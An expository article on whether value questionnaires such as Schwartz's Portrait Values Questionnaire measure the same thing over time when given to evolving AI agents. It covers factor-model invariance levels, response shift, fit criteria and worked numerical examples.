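# Longitudinal measurement invariance of value questionnaires in changing AI agents

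## What value questionnaires measure and what changes in an AI agent

A questionnaire has longitudinal measurement invariance if a respondent at a given level of the measured property would give the same answers, apart from chance, each time they took it. Psychologists and medical researchers developed the idea to compare people's scores across years or before and after a treatment. It now matters for AI agents too, because researchers have begun to give them questionnaires about values. An AI agent here is a language model that carries out tasks with tools and often keeps a memory between conversations.

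Suppose a company uses such an agent to answer its customers. On the first day, the company gives it a value questionnaire, and it scores 4.5 out of 6 on benevolence, the concern for the welfare of people one deals with often. Eight months later, the company repeats the questionnaire word for word, and the agent scores 5.5. The agent's values may have changed, so that it now gives other people's welfare more weight in its choices. Its use of the scale may have changed instead, so that after months of instructions to be warm and affirmative, it picks "very much like me" where it used to pick "like me". Or the items may now mean something else to it. For example, "the people around" one may have referred to nobody in particular on the first day, but now refer to several hundred named customers. Any of these changes could produce the higher score, and the company cannot tell from the score which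 one occurred.

Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager drew the same distinction in 1976 for surveys of organisational change. Schmitt, Pulakos and Lieblein (1984) quote the 1976 definitions in *Comparison of Three Techniques to Assess Group-Level Beta and Gamma Change*. In alpha change, the level of some state changes while the instrument's calibration and the domain stay constant. In beta change, the respondent has also recalibrated part of the scale. In gamma change, the respondent has redefined the domain itself.

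Medical researchers call changes that are not pure alpha change response shift. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, illustrate recalibration with a patient who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, then suffers renal colic, and afterwards rates the same back pain at 3 because the worst pain the patient can imagine is now worse. They also describe a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues in which participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after an intervention meant to make them less so, although interviews suggested that it had helped. Howard's group suspected that the participants had changed their standard for what counts as dogmatic. If so, response shift can make a real decrease look like an increase.

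### Schwartz's theory of basic values

Many studies that give value questionnaires to language models use instruments by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His theory treats values as goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. The original 1992 version lists ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) derives them from three requirements of human survival: biological needs, coordination between individuals, and the welfare of groups.

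The values form a circle. A single action can serve two adjacent values, while values on opposite sides conflict. Benevolence is next to universalism, the concern for all people and for nature, and opposite power and achievement. Two broad contrasts summarise the circle: self-transcendence (benevolence, universalism) against self-enhancement (power, achievement), and openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) against conservation (security, conformity, tradition). Hedonism lies between openness and self-enhancement.

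The circle of values is a continuum, like a colour wheel, so researchers can divide it into as many segments as they find useful. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides it into nineteen values. It splits benevolence into caring (devotion to the welfare of one's group) and dependability (being a reliable member of it). This split matters for the customer-service agent because its work might well increase the weight of dependability without changing that of caring, a difference that a single benevolence score would hide.

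The circle also provides a rough check on whether a changed score reflects a real change in values. If benevolence has really become a higher priority, power and achievement should have become lower ones. The check is rough because the evidence for the circle comes from differences between people, and a single respondent who changes over time may not follow the same pattern.

### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

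Schwartz's first instrument asked people to rate abstract terms such as "equality". It worked less well with adolescents and people with less schooling, so he developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which never mentions values. Each item is a short portrait of a person. One benevolence item describes someone who finds it very important to help others nearby and look after their well-being. The respondent rates how similar they are to this person on six labelled points, from "not like me at all" (1) to "very much like me" (6). Four of the options express similarity and only two dissimilarity, according to Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022). They explain that people tend to think it socially desirable to find values important, so answers tend to fall on the similarity side, where the scale needs finer divisions.

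The PVQ has a 21-item version for the European Social Survey, a 40-item version, and a revised 57-item version, the PVQ-RR, which measures the nineteen values with three items each. GESIS, a German social science institute, documents the scoring of the 21-item version. The raw score for a value is the mean of its items (two for benevolence). To compare priorities, the analyst then centres the score by subtracting the respondent's mean over all 21 items. This corrects for the tendency of some people to rate everything highly. It also fits the theory, in which behaviour follows from the relative importance of competing values.

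Centring subtracts the agent's mean rating over all items from its score on each value. Suppose its two benevolence ratings were 4 and 5 at deployment and 5 and 6 eight months later. If its mean over all items also rose, from 4.0 to 5.0, its centred benevolence score is 0.5 both times, so benevolence has not risen relative to its other values. If the overall mean stayed at 4.0, the centred score rose from 0.5 to 1.5.

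Centring removes only a shift that is equal across all items. If an agent starts to interpret just the two benevolence items differently, centring does not remove the resulting change in their scores. Centring can also mislead near the top of the scale. An item already rated 6 cannot rise, so when an agent raises all its other ratings, its highest values appear to lose priority. And if every value really did become more important to the respondent, centring would erase the change. Borg and Bardi (2016) raise this last objection in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, arguing that a person's mean rating partly measures how far values guide that person at all, and that analysts who discard it lose information.

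The habits of scale use that centring is meant to remove may be very strong in language models. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in models, cites a finding that response bias accounts for 9 to 16 per cent of the variance in people's answers and 81 to 90 per cent in models' answers. An operator should therefore seriously consider from the start that a change in scores may reflect a change in how the agent uses the scale.

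Comparison over time also requires the items to stay the same. The European Social Survey uses a new, shorter values scale from its twelfth round (2025–26) onward, and *Revision and cross cultural adaptation of the human values scale* acknowledges that this breaks the time series. An operator who rewords the items to suit a newer model breaks the series in the same way.

### Constructs, keying, reliability and validity

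Benevolence is a construct, an unobserved property that questionnaire answers are supposed to reflect. An item is a question or statement used as an indicator of it. For people, psychologists usually think of the construct as a lasting disposition. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, use the term "construct" more cautiously for models, to mean systematic patterns of response, without claiming an inner psychological state. They also raise the problem of construct equivalence, whether "values" means the same thing for a model as for a person. The problem is clear in Schwartz's theory, which derives values partly from biological needs that a model does not have.

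An item is forward-keyed if agreement indicates more of the construct and reverse-keyed if agreement indicates less. A questionnaire with both kinds can be used to detect respondents who agree with everything. *SDI 46 one page form scoring*, a guide to an attitude questionnaire, lists 19 pairs of items with opposed or highly inconsistent content and averages the answers to all 38 without reversing any. Someone who answers by content should score near the middle, while someone who agrees indiscriminately will score high. The 21 items of the PVQ are all forward-keyed, so this test isn't possible, and indiscriminate agreement raises all ten raw scores together.

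Reliability is the consistency of a measurement across items, occasions or versions of the test. The usual index of consistency across items is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items with equal variances and an average correlation *r* between them,

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Two items that correlate at 0.40 give an alpha of 0.57, and six such items give 0.80, so longer scales score better even when their items are no better. The averages that Schwartz reports for people are modest:

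| Instrument | Items | Benevolence items | Values scored | Average alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | 57 | 5 | 10 | 0.61 |
| PVQ-21 | 21 | 2 | 10 | 0.57 |
| PVQ-40 | 40 | 4 | 10 | 0.64 |
| PVQ-RR | 57 | 6 | 19, or the original 10 | 0.72 (19 values), 0.77 (10 values) |

Consistency across versions of a questionnaire matters when the same respondent takes it more than once. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of people who interact with language models, tested on 100 participants whether three blocks of PVQ-RR items were interchangeable. For the four broad groups of values, the agreement coefficient ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 for a single block and from 0.85 to 0.94 for the three blocks together.

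Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. High reliability does not establish it, as the formula for alpha shows. If 80 per cent of the variance in every item comes from a general tendency to agree, and the items share nothing else, any two items correlate at 0.80 and form a scale with an alpha of 0.89. The two benevolence items would therefore have the same alpha as a scale that pairs an item about helping others with one about being rich, and both scales would reliably measure the tendency to agree.

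A scale can have low reliability even when its items measure the intended construct. Schwartz and colleagues attribute the low alphas of the older instruments to a deliberate choice of diverse items, which cover a broad value better but correlate less with each other.

Evidence for validity has to come from elsewhere, such as the structure of the answers or their relation to behaviour. There is a good deal of such evidence for people. Schwartz and Cieciuch found the predicted order of the nineteen values around the circle in PVQ-RR answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* that the questionnaire measured the nineteen values consistently in 9,590 Chinese respondents. Because this evidence comes from people, the questionnaire's validity for a language model has to be tested separately.

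### What can change in an agent

Unlike a person, an AI agent has several parts that can change separately between two administrations of a questionnaire. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that improve through experience, models an agent's output *y* as a draw from P(*y* | *C*, θ), where θ is the model's weights and *C* is everything else that conditions the output, including the prompt, memories, skills and the program code that runs the agent. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides an agent into model, context, tools and architecture. It describes the agent's development as a function that takes the current agent, its recent actions and the feedback on them, and returns a new agent.

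The conversation context changes fastest. It holds the operator's instructions and the exchange so far, including earlier questionnaire items and the agent's answers. It normally disappears when the conversation ends.

Written memory lasts longer. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a store outside the frozen weights. It may hold raw logs of past work, corrected versions of those logs, or general rules drawn from many episodes. At each step the agent retrieves only the entries relevant to its current input, which during a questionnaire is the item. A portrait of a helpful person may therefore bring up notes about grateful customers, while a portrait of a rich person brings up nothing. Memory can thus change the answers to some items but not others, and centring cannot remove that kind of change.

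Memory can also affect questionnaire answers by accident. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) warns in its reporting checklist that earlier conversations can influence the answers unless the researcher disables persistent memory.

An agent's stored skills and tools can also change. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes an agent that works in rounds. In each round, one component picks skills from a library, the agent attempts the task with them, and another component records any lessons as new skills. After enough rounds, the agent works from instructions that no human wrote. The weights change only if the agent continues training or the operator replaces the model, and then every answer may change at once.

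A score therefore belongs to an agent state, meaning the weights, memory, context, tools and stored skills at the time of questioning. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes that every behavioural profile include the model version, tools, memory policy, prompts and sampling settings used to produce it, and an expiry date. Without such a record from both occasions, the operator in the opening case could not tell what had changed between them.

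### Three kinds of variation

Studies of values in language models compare different things, and their results are easy to confuse. Some compare one model with another. For example, *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) reports benevolence scores between 4.1 and 5.9 for fourteen models. These scores are not on the questionnaire's own scale, since another value in the same table reaches 7.2. Such differences between models reflect their separate training histories.

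Other studies compare copies of one model that differ in their instructions or memories. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) induces different values in language models and gives them the 40-item PVQ to simulate a human population. Such interventions can produce widely different scores. In *Human Values Matter* (2026), one model scored 4.50 on benevolence by default, 5.60 under one setting of the experimenters' value control and 1.21 under the other. Because the experimenters created this variation, the pattern among the answers may show how the model interprets instructions about values but reveal little about the values it would display without them.

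The opening case concerns one agent over time, so results from different models or copies are not enough to resolve it. If models that rate one benevolence item highly also rate the other highly, alpha across models will be high, but a single agent's ratings of the two items may still diverge as its memory fills. Repeated answers from one agent also do not make up a population of respondents, which limits the statistics an analyst can apply to them.

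Two studies track change within individual respondents. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gives simulated characters value profiles from the World Values Survey and compares each character's position in its first two conversations with its position over the whole history. By the stricter of two criteria, 1.9 per cent of characters drifted with GPT-4o and 6.4 per cent with Gemma-4-E4B. The whole history includes the first two conversations, which reduces the measured change. The distribution of values across all the characters could still differ markedly from the intended one when few individuals drifted, so stability within respondents does not establish accuracy across them.

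*Don't Ask* (2026) follows eight models over ten turns of conversation, using probes that estimate states such as wellbeing or interest from a model's internal activity. Before interpreting drift in the readings, the researchers tested whether the probes could still separate models instructed to be at opposite ends of each state after the first turn. The probes separated them in the expected direction for all 32 combinations of model and state. However, the average distance between the two ends shrank from 3.2 standard deviations at the first turn to 2.4 afterwards for interest, and from 2.5 to 1.9 for impulsivity. For these two states, the probes had become less sensitive within a single conversation, so the same difference in instructions produced a smaller difference in the readings.

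## The formal theory of invariance over time

Two equal readings from a probe that has lost sensitivity do not mean equal states. For questionnaires, psychometricians have worked out exactly what has to stay constant before two scores are comparable. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gives the standard definition and credits it to Mellenbergh. Let *x* be a respondent's answers, *w* the respondent's level on the construct, and *v* any attribute that divides respondents into groups. The answers are measurement invariant with respect to *v* if

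F(*x* | *w*, *v*) = F(*x* | *w*)

for every combination of *x*, *w* and *v* that can occur, where F is the probability distribution of the answers. In a longitudinal study, *v* is the wave, meaning the occasion on which respondents take the questionnaire. The equation puts no limit on how far their values move between waves. It requires only that respondents at the same level of the construct have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever wave they answer in.

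Suppose the customer-service agent, at its present level of benevolence, has a 70 per cent chance of answering an item with "like me" (5) and a 30 per cent chance of answering "very much like me" (6). Eight months later its benevolence is the same, but the chances are 40 and 60 per cent. Invariance has therefore failed, and the agent's average answer has risen from 5.3 to 5.6.

Meredith warns that invariance with respect to one attribute does not guarantee invariance across finer divisions. A test may be invariant between men and women but fail to be invariant once the analyst also divides them by age. Similarly, a questionnaire could measure values the same way in January and September for agents on average, but differently for those with long memories.

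### The factor model

Nobody can check the definition directly, because nobody observes *w*. Analysts therefore assume a model of how the construct produces the answers, usually the linear factor model. For item *i* at wave *t*,

xᵢₜ = τᵢₜ + λᵢₜηₜ + εᵢₜ

or in words, answer = intercept + loading × construct + residual. The intercept τ is the expected answer when the construct η is at zero. The loading λ is the number of points by which the expected answer rises when the construct rises by one unit. The residual ε holds whatever else affects the answer, including chance and the item's own specific content. If κₜ is the average level of the construct at wave *t*, then

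mean of xᵢₜ = τᵢₜ + λᵢₜκₜ.

An unobserved construct has no natural unit or zero, so the analyst has to choose them. The usual choice is to set the loading of the first item to 1, which gives the construct that item's unit, and the construct's mean at the first wave to 0. Each later mean is then the change since the first wave. *Testing Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Dutch PSS-10, MBI-ES, and PANAS* (Van de Velde, Weijters and Levecque, 2026) uses these settings for well-being questionnaires given to 237 Flemish teachers three times in six months.

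The model estimates loadings from how answers vary together across respondents. If people who rate one benevolence item highly also tend to rate another highly, both items get high loadings. A single agent that answers once per wave provides no such variation, so the model needs either many respondents or a substitute for them.

### Four levels of invariance

Analysts test invariance in steps, holding another set of parameters equal across waves at each step. Vandenberg and Lance proposed one such sequence in *A Review and Synthesis of the Measurement Invariance Literature* (2000). They call invariance a logical prerequisite for comparing groups and complain that organisational researchers rarely test it.

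Configural invariance requires the same number of factors at each wave, with the same items loading on each. If it holds, the analyst can conclude that the construct has kept its structure, but cannot compare levels of the construct across waves. It would fail if six benevolence items formed one factor at the first wave and later split into two, one for caring and one for dependability.

Metric invariance adds equal loadings, so that a one-unit change in the construct moves a given item by the same number of points at every wave. The analyst can then compare correlations and regression coefficients that involve the construct. *Developmental Dynamics of General and School-Subject-Specific Components of Academic Self-Concept, Academic Interest* says that this level lets researchers study whether respondents keep their rank order and what predicts their change. In *Psychological and Behavioral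 Pathways from Perceived Teacher Support to School Belonging*, a three-wave study of 1,273 vocational students, metric invariance held for all constructs, but the next level failed for several. The researchers therefore reported how teacher support was associated with later belonging and made no claim about whether belonging had risen or fallen.

Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts and is required for comparing means. Without it, an item's average can change even when the construct does not. Meredith calls the combination of equal loadings and equal intercepts strong factorial invariance. It implies that every difference in item means results from a difference in the construct, so an analyst who models only the correlations between items cannot test it.

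This level of invariance failed in Meredith's own data. He fitted a model with three ability factors to twelve cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men. When he required the three factors to account for all sex differences and held the residual variances equal, the model fitted poorly (χ² = 191.05 on 137 degrees of freedom, p = 0.002). It fitted well only when he allowed some tests to have sex differences that the factors did not explain. One of these was a test of general information, and Meredith thinks the men's higher level of education almost surely explains the difference. Comparing men's and women's scores on that test would therefore have confused differences in education with differences in ability.

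Strict invariance also requires equal residual variances. Van de Velde and colleagues consider this less critical for many analyses, since the means are already comparable, but Wu, Li and Zumbo call it necessary for comparing constructs, including between different times for the same respondents. Meredith's argument for it is that if test scores are noisier in one group than in another, equally qualified applicants from the two groups have different chances of passing a cut-off. The same could happen to an agent over time. Suppose an operator investigates whenever a benevolence score falls below 4, and the agent's expected score is 4.5. If the residual standard deviation is 0.25, about 2 per cent of scores fall below 4. If it grows to 0.5, about 16 per cent do, although neither the agent's benevolence nor its expected score has changed.

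Even strict invariance of the factor model is not quite the same as the original definition, which covers the whole distribution of answers. An item's residual variance is the sum of the variance from its specific content and the variance from measurement error. It could stay constant while one part grew and the other shrank by the same amount. Meredith judges this extremely unlikely but does not offer a proof.

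Widaman, Ferrer and Conger note in *Factorial Invariance Within Longitudinal Structural Equation Models* (2010) that developmental researchers traditionally compute one scale score per person per occasion and assume that it reflects the same construct each time. With several items per construct, researchers can use these tests to check that assumption. If the invariance constraints hold, the estimated levels of the construct at each wave are on the same metric.

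### The same respondents, asked again

Unlike a comparison between groups, which uses different people in each group, a panel study surveys the same people repeatedly, so their answers at different waves depend on one another. *Measurement Invariance in Longitudinal Bifactor Models* explains that analysts often handle this by putting each respondent's answers from all waves in one row of data and fitting a single model.

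That model needs to allow for the specific content of each item. A nurse may rate an item about looking after others higher than the other benevolence items at every wave, because it describes the job. The covariance between the answers to one item at two waves therefore has two parts:

cov(xᵢ₁, xᵢ₂) = λᵢ₁λᵢ₂ cov(η₁, η₂) + cov(εᵢ₁, εᵢ₂).

Setting the last term to zero attributes the whole covariance to the construct, which then looks more stable than it is. Van de Velde and colleagues avoided this by letting the residuals of the same item correlate across waves. Doing so probably matters even more for a language model, which may answer a repeated item the same way simply because the wording is the same.

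### Ordered response categories

The linear model treats answers as points on a continuous scale, but the PVQ offers six ordered options. A more exact model assumes that each item has an underlying continuous response, which five thresholds cut into six categories. A respondent picks "very much like me" when the underlying response exceeds the highest threshold. *Does strict invariance matter* lists intercepts, thresholds, loadings and residual variances as the parameters that an analyst of ordered items has to consider.

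Thresholds let us define precisely the possibility that an agent has changed only how it uses the scale. Suppose the underlying responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the highest threshold is at 1.0. About 16 per cent of answers are then "very much like me". This share rises to 31 per cent if the threshold drops to 0.5, or if the threshold stays at 1.0 and the mean rises by 0.5.

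With a single item, an analyst can separate these two explanations only by making assumptions. Six categories yield five independent proportions per wave, but the model has seven unknowns: five thresholds, a mean and a variance. In *Implications of Alternative Parameterizations in Structural Equation Models for Longitudinal Categorical Variables*, Bianconcini and Bollen (2025) compare ways of supplying the two missing constraints. By default, Mplus and lavaan set the mean to 0 and the variance to 1 at every wave. This works for a single wave, but across waves it removes the changes in mean and variance that researchers may want to study. Another method applies those settings only at the first wave and assumes that two thresholds stay the same in later waves. A third, by Jöreskog, fixes the first two thresholds at 0 and 1 at every wave.

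Both methods that allow the mean to change therefore assume that two thresholds are invariant. An item with six options has five thresholds, so the analyst can test the stability of the other three. An item with three options has only two thresholds, so none are left to test.

The choice can alter a study's conclusions. Bianconcini and Bollen used all three methods to analyse the same answers about drug use, depressive symptoms and general health, collected from 5,309 young Americans over six waves. Under the default, neither depressive symptoms nor health predicted later drug use. Under the second method, health predicted drug use at two later waves, and under Jöreskog's, depressive symptoms predicted it in late adolescence.

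### Deciding whether a level holds

To test a level, the analyst fits the model with and without the new constraints and checks how much worse it fits with them. The oldest criterion is the difference in chi-square, which measures the gap between the observed means and covariances and those the model implies. If the difference is too large to attribute to chance, the analyst rejects the constraints.

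Chi-square grows in proportion to sample size, so in a large sample it condemns trivial differences. A given misfit adds about 100 times as much to it in a sample of 20,000 as in one of 200. Analysts therefore also use two indices that adjust for this:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × *N*)]

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

Here df is the degrees of freedom, *N* is the number of respondents, and χ²₀ and df₀ are the values for a baseline model in which the items are unrelated. RMSEA measures misfit per degree of freedom, so lower is better. CFI measures how much the model improves on the baseline, and its best value is 1. By the usual rules, a level holds if CFI falls by no more than 0.010 and RMSEA rises by no more than 0.015.

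The teachers' answers to the ten negative-affect items, such as "scared" and "upset", show how these criteria can disagree:

| Model | χ² (df) | RMSEA | CFI | Compared with | Change in χ² (df) | Change in CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 557.11 (348) | 0.050 | 0.895 | – | – | – |
| Metric | 579.46 (366) | 0.050 | 0.893 | Configural | 22.35 (18) | −0.002 |
| Scalar | 612.71 (384) | 0.050 | 0.885 | Metric | 33.25 (18), p < 0.05 | −0.008 |
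| Partial scalar | 602.66 (380) | 0.050 | 0.888 | Metric | 23.21 (14) | −0.005 |
| Strict | 621.62 (400) | 0.048 | 0.889 | Partial scalar | 18.96 (20) | +0.001 |

The scalar step holds ten intercepts equal at two later waves, which makes twenty constraints, but it also estimates two new construct means, so it adds eighteen degrees of freedom. The chi-square test showed significantly worse fit. CFI fell by 0.008, which is within the usual limit but exceeds the limit of 0.005 that Van de Velde and colleagues had adopted for samples of up to 300. They rejected scalar invariance. A researcher who applied only the usual rules for CFI and RMSEA would have accepted it and compared the means.

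RMSEA hardly changed, because the eighteen new degrees of freedom offset the extra misfit. In *Comparing RMSEA-Based Indices for Assessing Measurement Invariance in Confirmatory Factor Models*, Beribisky and Hancock (2023) study an alternative, RMSEA_D, which applies the RMSEA formula only to the differences in chi-square and degrees of freedom. They show that RMSEA_D is more sensitive than the simple change in RMSEA, and increasingly so as the number of items grows. For the teachers' scalar step, RMSEA_D is about 0.06, while the change in RMSEA is less than 0.001.

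Corbelli, Levantini and colleagues (2024) found a clearer failure of invariance in *Assessing Callous-Unemotional Traits Across Early Adolescence*. They gave about 730 pupils in Naples a 24-item questionnaire on callous-unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt, in the sixth grade and again in the eighth. Of several published short versions, an eleven-item one fitted the first-wave answers best, so they tested it for invariance. Equal loadings lowered CFI by only 0.002. Equal intercepts lowered it by 0.051 and raised chi-square by 121.27 on nine degrees of freedom, so they advised against comparing raw scores between the two ages. Even here RMSEA, reported to two decimals, rose only from 0.04 to 0.05. Their configural model has 86 degrees of freedom, exactly twice the 43 of their single-wave model, which suggests that they treated the two waves as separate groups of pupils and did not model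 the dependence between them.

The cut-offs are open to dispute. Meade, Johnson and Braddy (2008), in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, found in simulations that a much stricter limit of 0.002 for the change in CFI worked well. *Assessing the Dimensional Structure and Measurement Invariance of STABLE-2007 Scores*, a study with ordered ratings, uses that limit for CFI and a limit of 0.01 for the change in RMSEA at the scalar level, but allows RMSEA to rise by up to 0.05 at the metric level. According to *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance* (2007), the change in fit depends on how the pattern of differences interacts with the proportion of invariant items. The same fall of 0.010 in CFI can therefore reflect different amounts of bias.

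*Evaluating Model Fit of Measurement Models in Confirmatory Factor Analysis* attributes part of the problem to researchers applying cut-offs everywhere when these come from simulations of very narrow conditions. *The simulation-cum-ROC approach* describes a remedy in which the analyst simulates many samples from a correct model with the same features as the real study, and sets the cut-off at, for example, the worst 5 per cent of the resulting fit values. This would suit studies of AI agents, whose answers may differ considerably from the simulated data behind the published cut-offs.

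### Partial invariance

A single non-invariant item is enough to violate full scalar invariance. Van de Velde and colleagues list thirteen earlier longitudinal studies of their three questionnaires. Eleven tested for full scalar invariance, and nine of those found support for it. When it fails, an analyst can test for partial invariance by releasing the constraints on the items responsible and keeping the rest. Van de Velde and colleagues cite simulations in which comparisons of means remained valid as long as at least two items per construct were invariant.

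In the teachers' data, releasing the intercepts of "scared" and "distressed" brought the remaining difference in chi-square to 23.21 on fourteen degrees of freedom, just below the 5 per cent critical value of 23.68. The two intercepts had fallen from 2.51 to 2.14 and from 2.60 to 2.28. If these falls exclude the change in negative affect itself, the two items alone lowered the ten-item average by about 0.07. The observed average fell by 0.17, from 2.55 to 2.38, so around two fifths of that fall would not reflect a general decline in negative affect.

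Analysts release thresholds in the same way. In *The validity of the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire (SDQ) for children*, holding thresholds equal lowered CFI by 0.020 in the ratings of 216 parents. Releasing seven thresholds reduced the drop to 0.008.

Searching for the worst-fitting items can also pick up chance features of the sample, so Van de Velde and colleagues advise researchers to have a substantive reason for each constraint they release. Partial invariance depends on an assumption about which items stayed the same.

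### A worked example

Suppose three benevolence items have loadings of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, and an operator averages them into a score. The table gives the change in each item's mean between two waves for each of four possible causes.

| Item | Loading | Construct rises by 0.375 | Third intercept rises by 0.9 | Intercepts rise in proportion to loadings | All intercepts rise by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
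| 1 | 1.0 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.225 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.3 |
| Average score | – | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The score rises by 0.3 in every column, but benevolence has risen only in the first. An operator who looked only at the score would treat all four cases alike.

A test of scalar invariance easily detects the isolated shift in the third item. If the intercepts had stayed the same, the item means would have changed in the ratio 1 : 0.8 : 0.6. The best least-squares fit to that pattern is a rise of 0.27 in the construct, which predicts changes of 0.27, 0.216 and 0.162 and is off by more than 0.7 points on the third item. In the agent's case, the shifted item could be the one about "the people around" the respondent, after the agent's memory has filled with named customers.

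The test shows that something other than the construct moved, but it cannot determine which item was responsible. Whatever change *c* the analyst assumes in the construct, the model can reproduce the data exactly if each intercept changes by

(change in the item's mean) − λᵢ × *c*.

If *c* is 0, only the third intercept moved, by 0.9. If *c* is 1.5, the third item is invariant and the other two intercepts fell, by 1.5 and 1.2. Analysts prefer the first account because it leaves two items unchanged instead of one. That preference is sensible when items drift for unrelated reasons, but it leads to the wrong account when one cause, such as a new instruction from the operator, shifts most of the items together. The PVQ-21 has only two benevolence items, so neither can be in the majority, and if they imply different values of *c*, the analyst has no basis within the scale for choosing between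 them.

### What a passing test can miss

In the table, the first and third causes produce identical numbers. If every intercept rises by *c* times the item's loading, the mean of item *i* becomes

τᵢ + *c*λᵢ + λᵢκ = τᵢ + λᵢ(κ + *c*),

which is exactly what a rise of *c* in the construct would produce. The covariances between items do not change in either case. The scalar model therefore fits perfectly, no sample is large enough to reveal the difference, and the analyst reports a rise in benevolence that may not have happened.

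Ordinary response bias can produce a shift that is nearly proportional to the loadings. Suppose a respondent becomes more inclined to agree with any statement, so that all three intercepts rise by 0.3, as in the last column. The best-fitting explanation without bias is a rise of 0.36 in the construct, which predicts changes of 0.36, 0.288 and 0.216. These differ from 0.3 by at most 0.084, which a small study could easily miss. If the three loadings were equal, a uniform shift would be exactly proportional and impossible to detect. So the more similar a scale's loadings are, the harder it is to detect a general change in agreement.

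Meredith's account of item bias helps explain such shifts. He argues that bias probably arises when answers also depend on other unobserved properties that the test was not meant to measure, such as a tendency to agree. If the average level of this tendency rises between waves, each item's intercept rises according to how strongly the item depends on it. The shift cannot be detected when the items depend on the tendency in the same proportions as they depend on the construct.

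If some items are reverse-keyed, a general rise in agreement no longer shifts item scores in proportion to their loadings. A fourth item with a loading of −0.6 would fall by 0.225 if the construct rose by 0.375, whereas a general rise in agreement would raise it by 0.3. The PVQ has no reverse-keyed items, and they would not help against every kind of bias. A respondent who has become keener to appear benevolent will agree more with the forward-keyed items and less with the reverse-keyed ones, as a more benevolent respondent would. Distinguishing the two requires evidence from outside the questionnaire, such as behaviour.

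A similar problem affects the loadings. If they all double, the covariances between items quadruple, just as they would if the loadings stayed the same and the construct's standard deviation doubled. When respondents begin to use the full width of the scale, a test of metric invariance therefore still passes, and their values appear to have grown further apart.

### Response shift in the model

The factor model defines more precisely the three kinds of change that Golembiewski and colleagues named in 1976. In alpha change, only κ changes. Beta change, in which respondents recalibrate the scale, shifts the intercepts or thresholds and can also rescale the loadings. Gamma change, in which respondents redefine the domain, alters which items belong to which factor.

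Health researchers later drew the distinctions differently. In 1999 Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz (not Shalom Schwartz) described three kinds of response shift: recalibration, in which a person's internal standards change; reprioritisation, in which the relative importance of the construct's parts changes; and reconceptualisation, in which the person redefines the construct itself. In 2005 Frans Oort matched each kind to a parameter of the factor model. He also split recalibration into uniform, which moves answers in one direction, and non-uniform, which changes their spread.

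| What changes between waves | Level that fails | Oort's term | Golembiewski's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the construct | None | True change | Alpha |
| Intercepts | Scalar | Uniform recalibration | Beta |
| Residual variances | Strict | Non-uniform recalibration | No exact counterpart |
| Sizes of the loadings | Metric | Reprioritisation | Beta or gamma |
| Pattern of the loadings | Configural | Reconceptualisation | Gamma |

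These labels describe what happened to the parameters, and the psychological cause remains a matter of interpretation. Corbelli and colleagues found that intercepts changed while loadings stayed stable, and they offer two explanations. The pupils met new social and academic situations between the ages of twelve and fourteen, which may have changed how far they agreed with the items without changing how they understood them. Or they may have come to interpret the content differently, which sounds more like reconceptualisation. A changed intercept is compatible with both explanations, and it may also reflect a real but narrow change in values, as when an agent comes to care more about being reliable but only one benevolence item mentions reliability.

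Both schemes miss a recalibration that shifts every item in proportion to its loading. The intercepts still appear equal, so the shift counts as true change in Oort's method and would count as alpha change in Golembiewski's terms.

Reprioritisation raises a difficulty specific to value questionnaires. In a study of quality of life, a patient who starts to weigh family more heavily than mobility has changed the standard they judge by, and the researcher wants to remove that effect from the estimate of health. In a study of values, the researcher wants to measure the weight a respondent gives to different goals. If dependability comes to count for more within an agent's benevolence and caring for less, a researcher who models benevolence as one broad factor may find a change in loadings and conclude that the instrument has failed. A researcher who models caring and dependability as separate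 factors could interpret the same answers as true change in two values.

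## Human panel studies of value questionnaires

The largest test of whether people's answers to a value questionnaire stay comparable over time uses data from the European Social Survey, which has given the 21-item PVQ to national samples about every two years since 2002. *Measurement invariance of human values across time and countries* covers eleven rounds, up to 2024, with 261 samples and 374,565 respondents. Schwartz's model of values fitted the data as a whole, but only 17 of the 35 countries that had taken part more than once showed metric invariance over time. The model's fit also worsened over the years, and the basic structure of values changed.

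By the usual standard, comparing average values between rounds requires scalar invariance, which in turn requires metric invariance, so the averages for the other 18 countries cannot be soundly compared. This is compatible with the good overall fit, because estimates from pooled data average out the differences between rounds.

These surveys are repeated cross-sections, so each round questions new people. The youngest adults in the 2024 round were not yet born in 2002. If the questionnaire fails the invariance test, individuals may have come to read the items differently, or a generation that always read them differently may have replaced an older one. The questionnaire could also pass even if individuals' readings changed in opposite directions.

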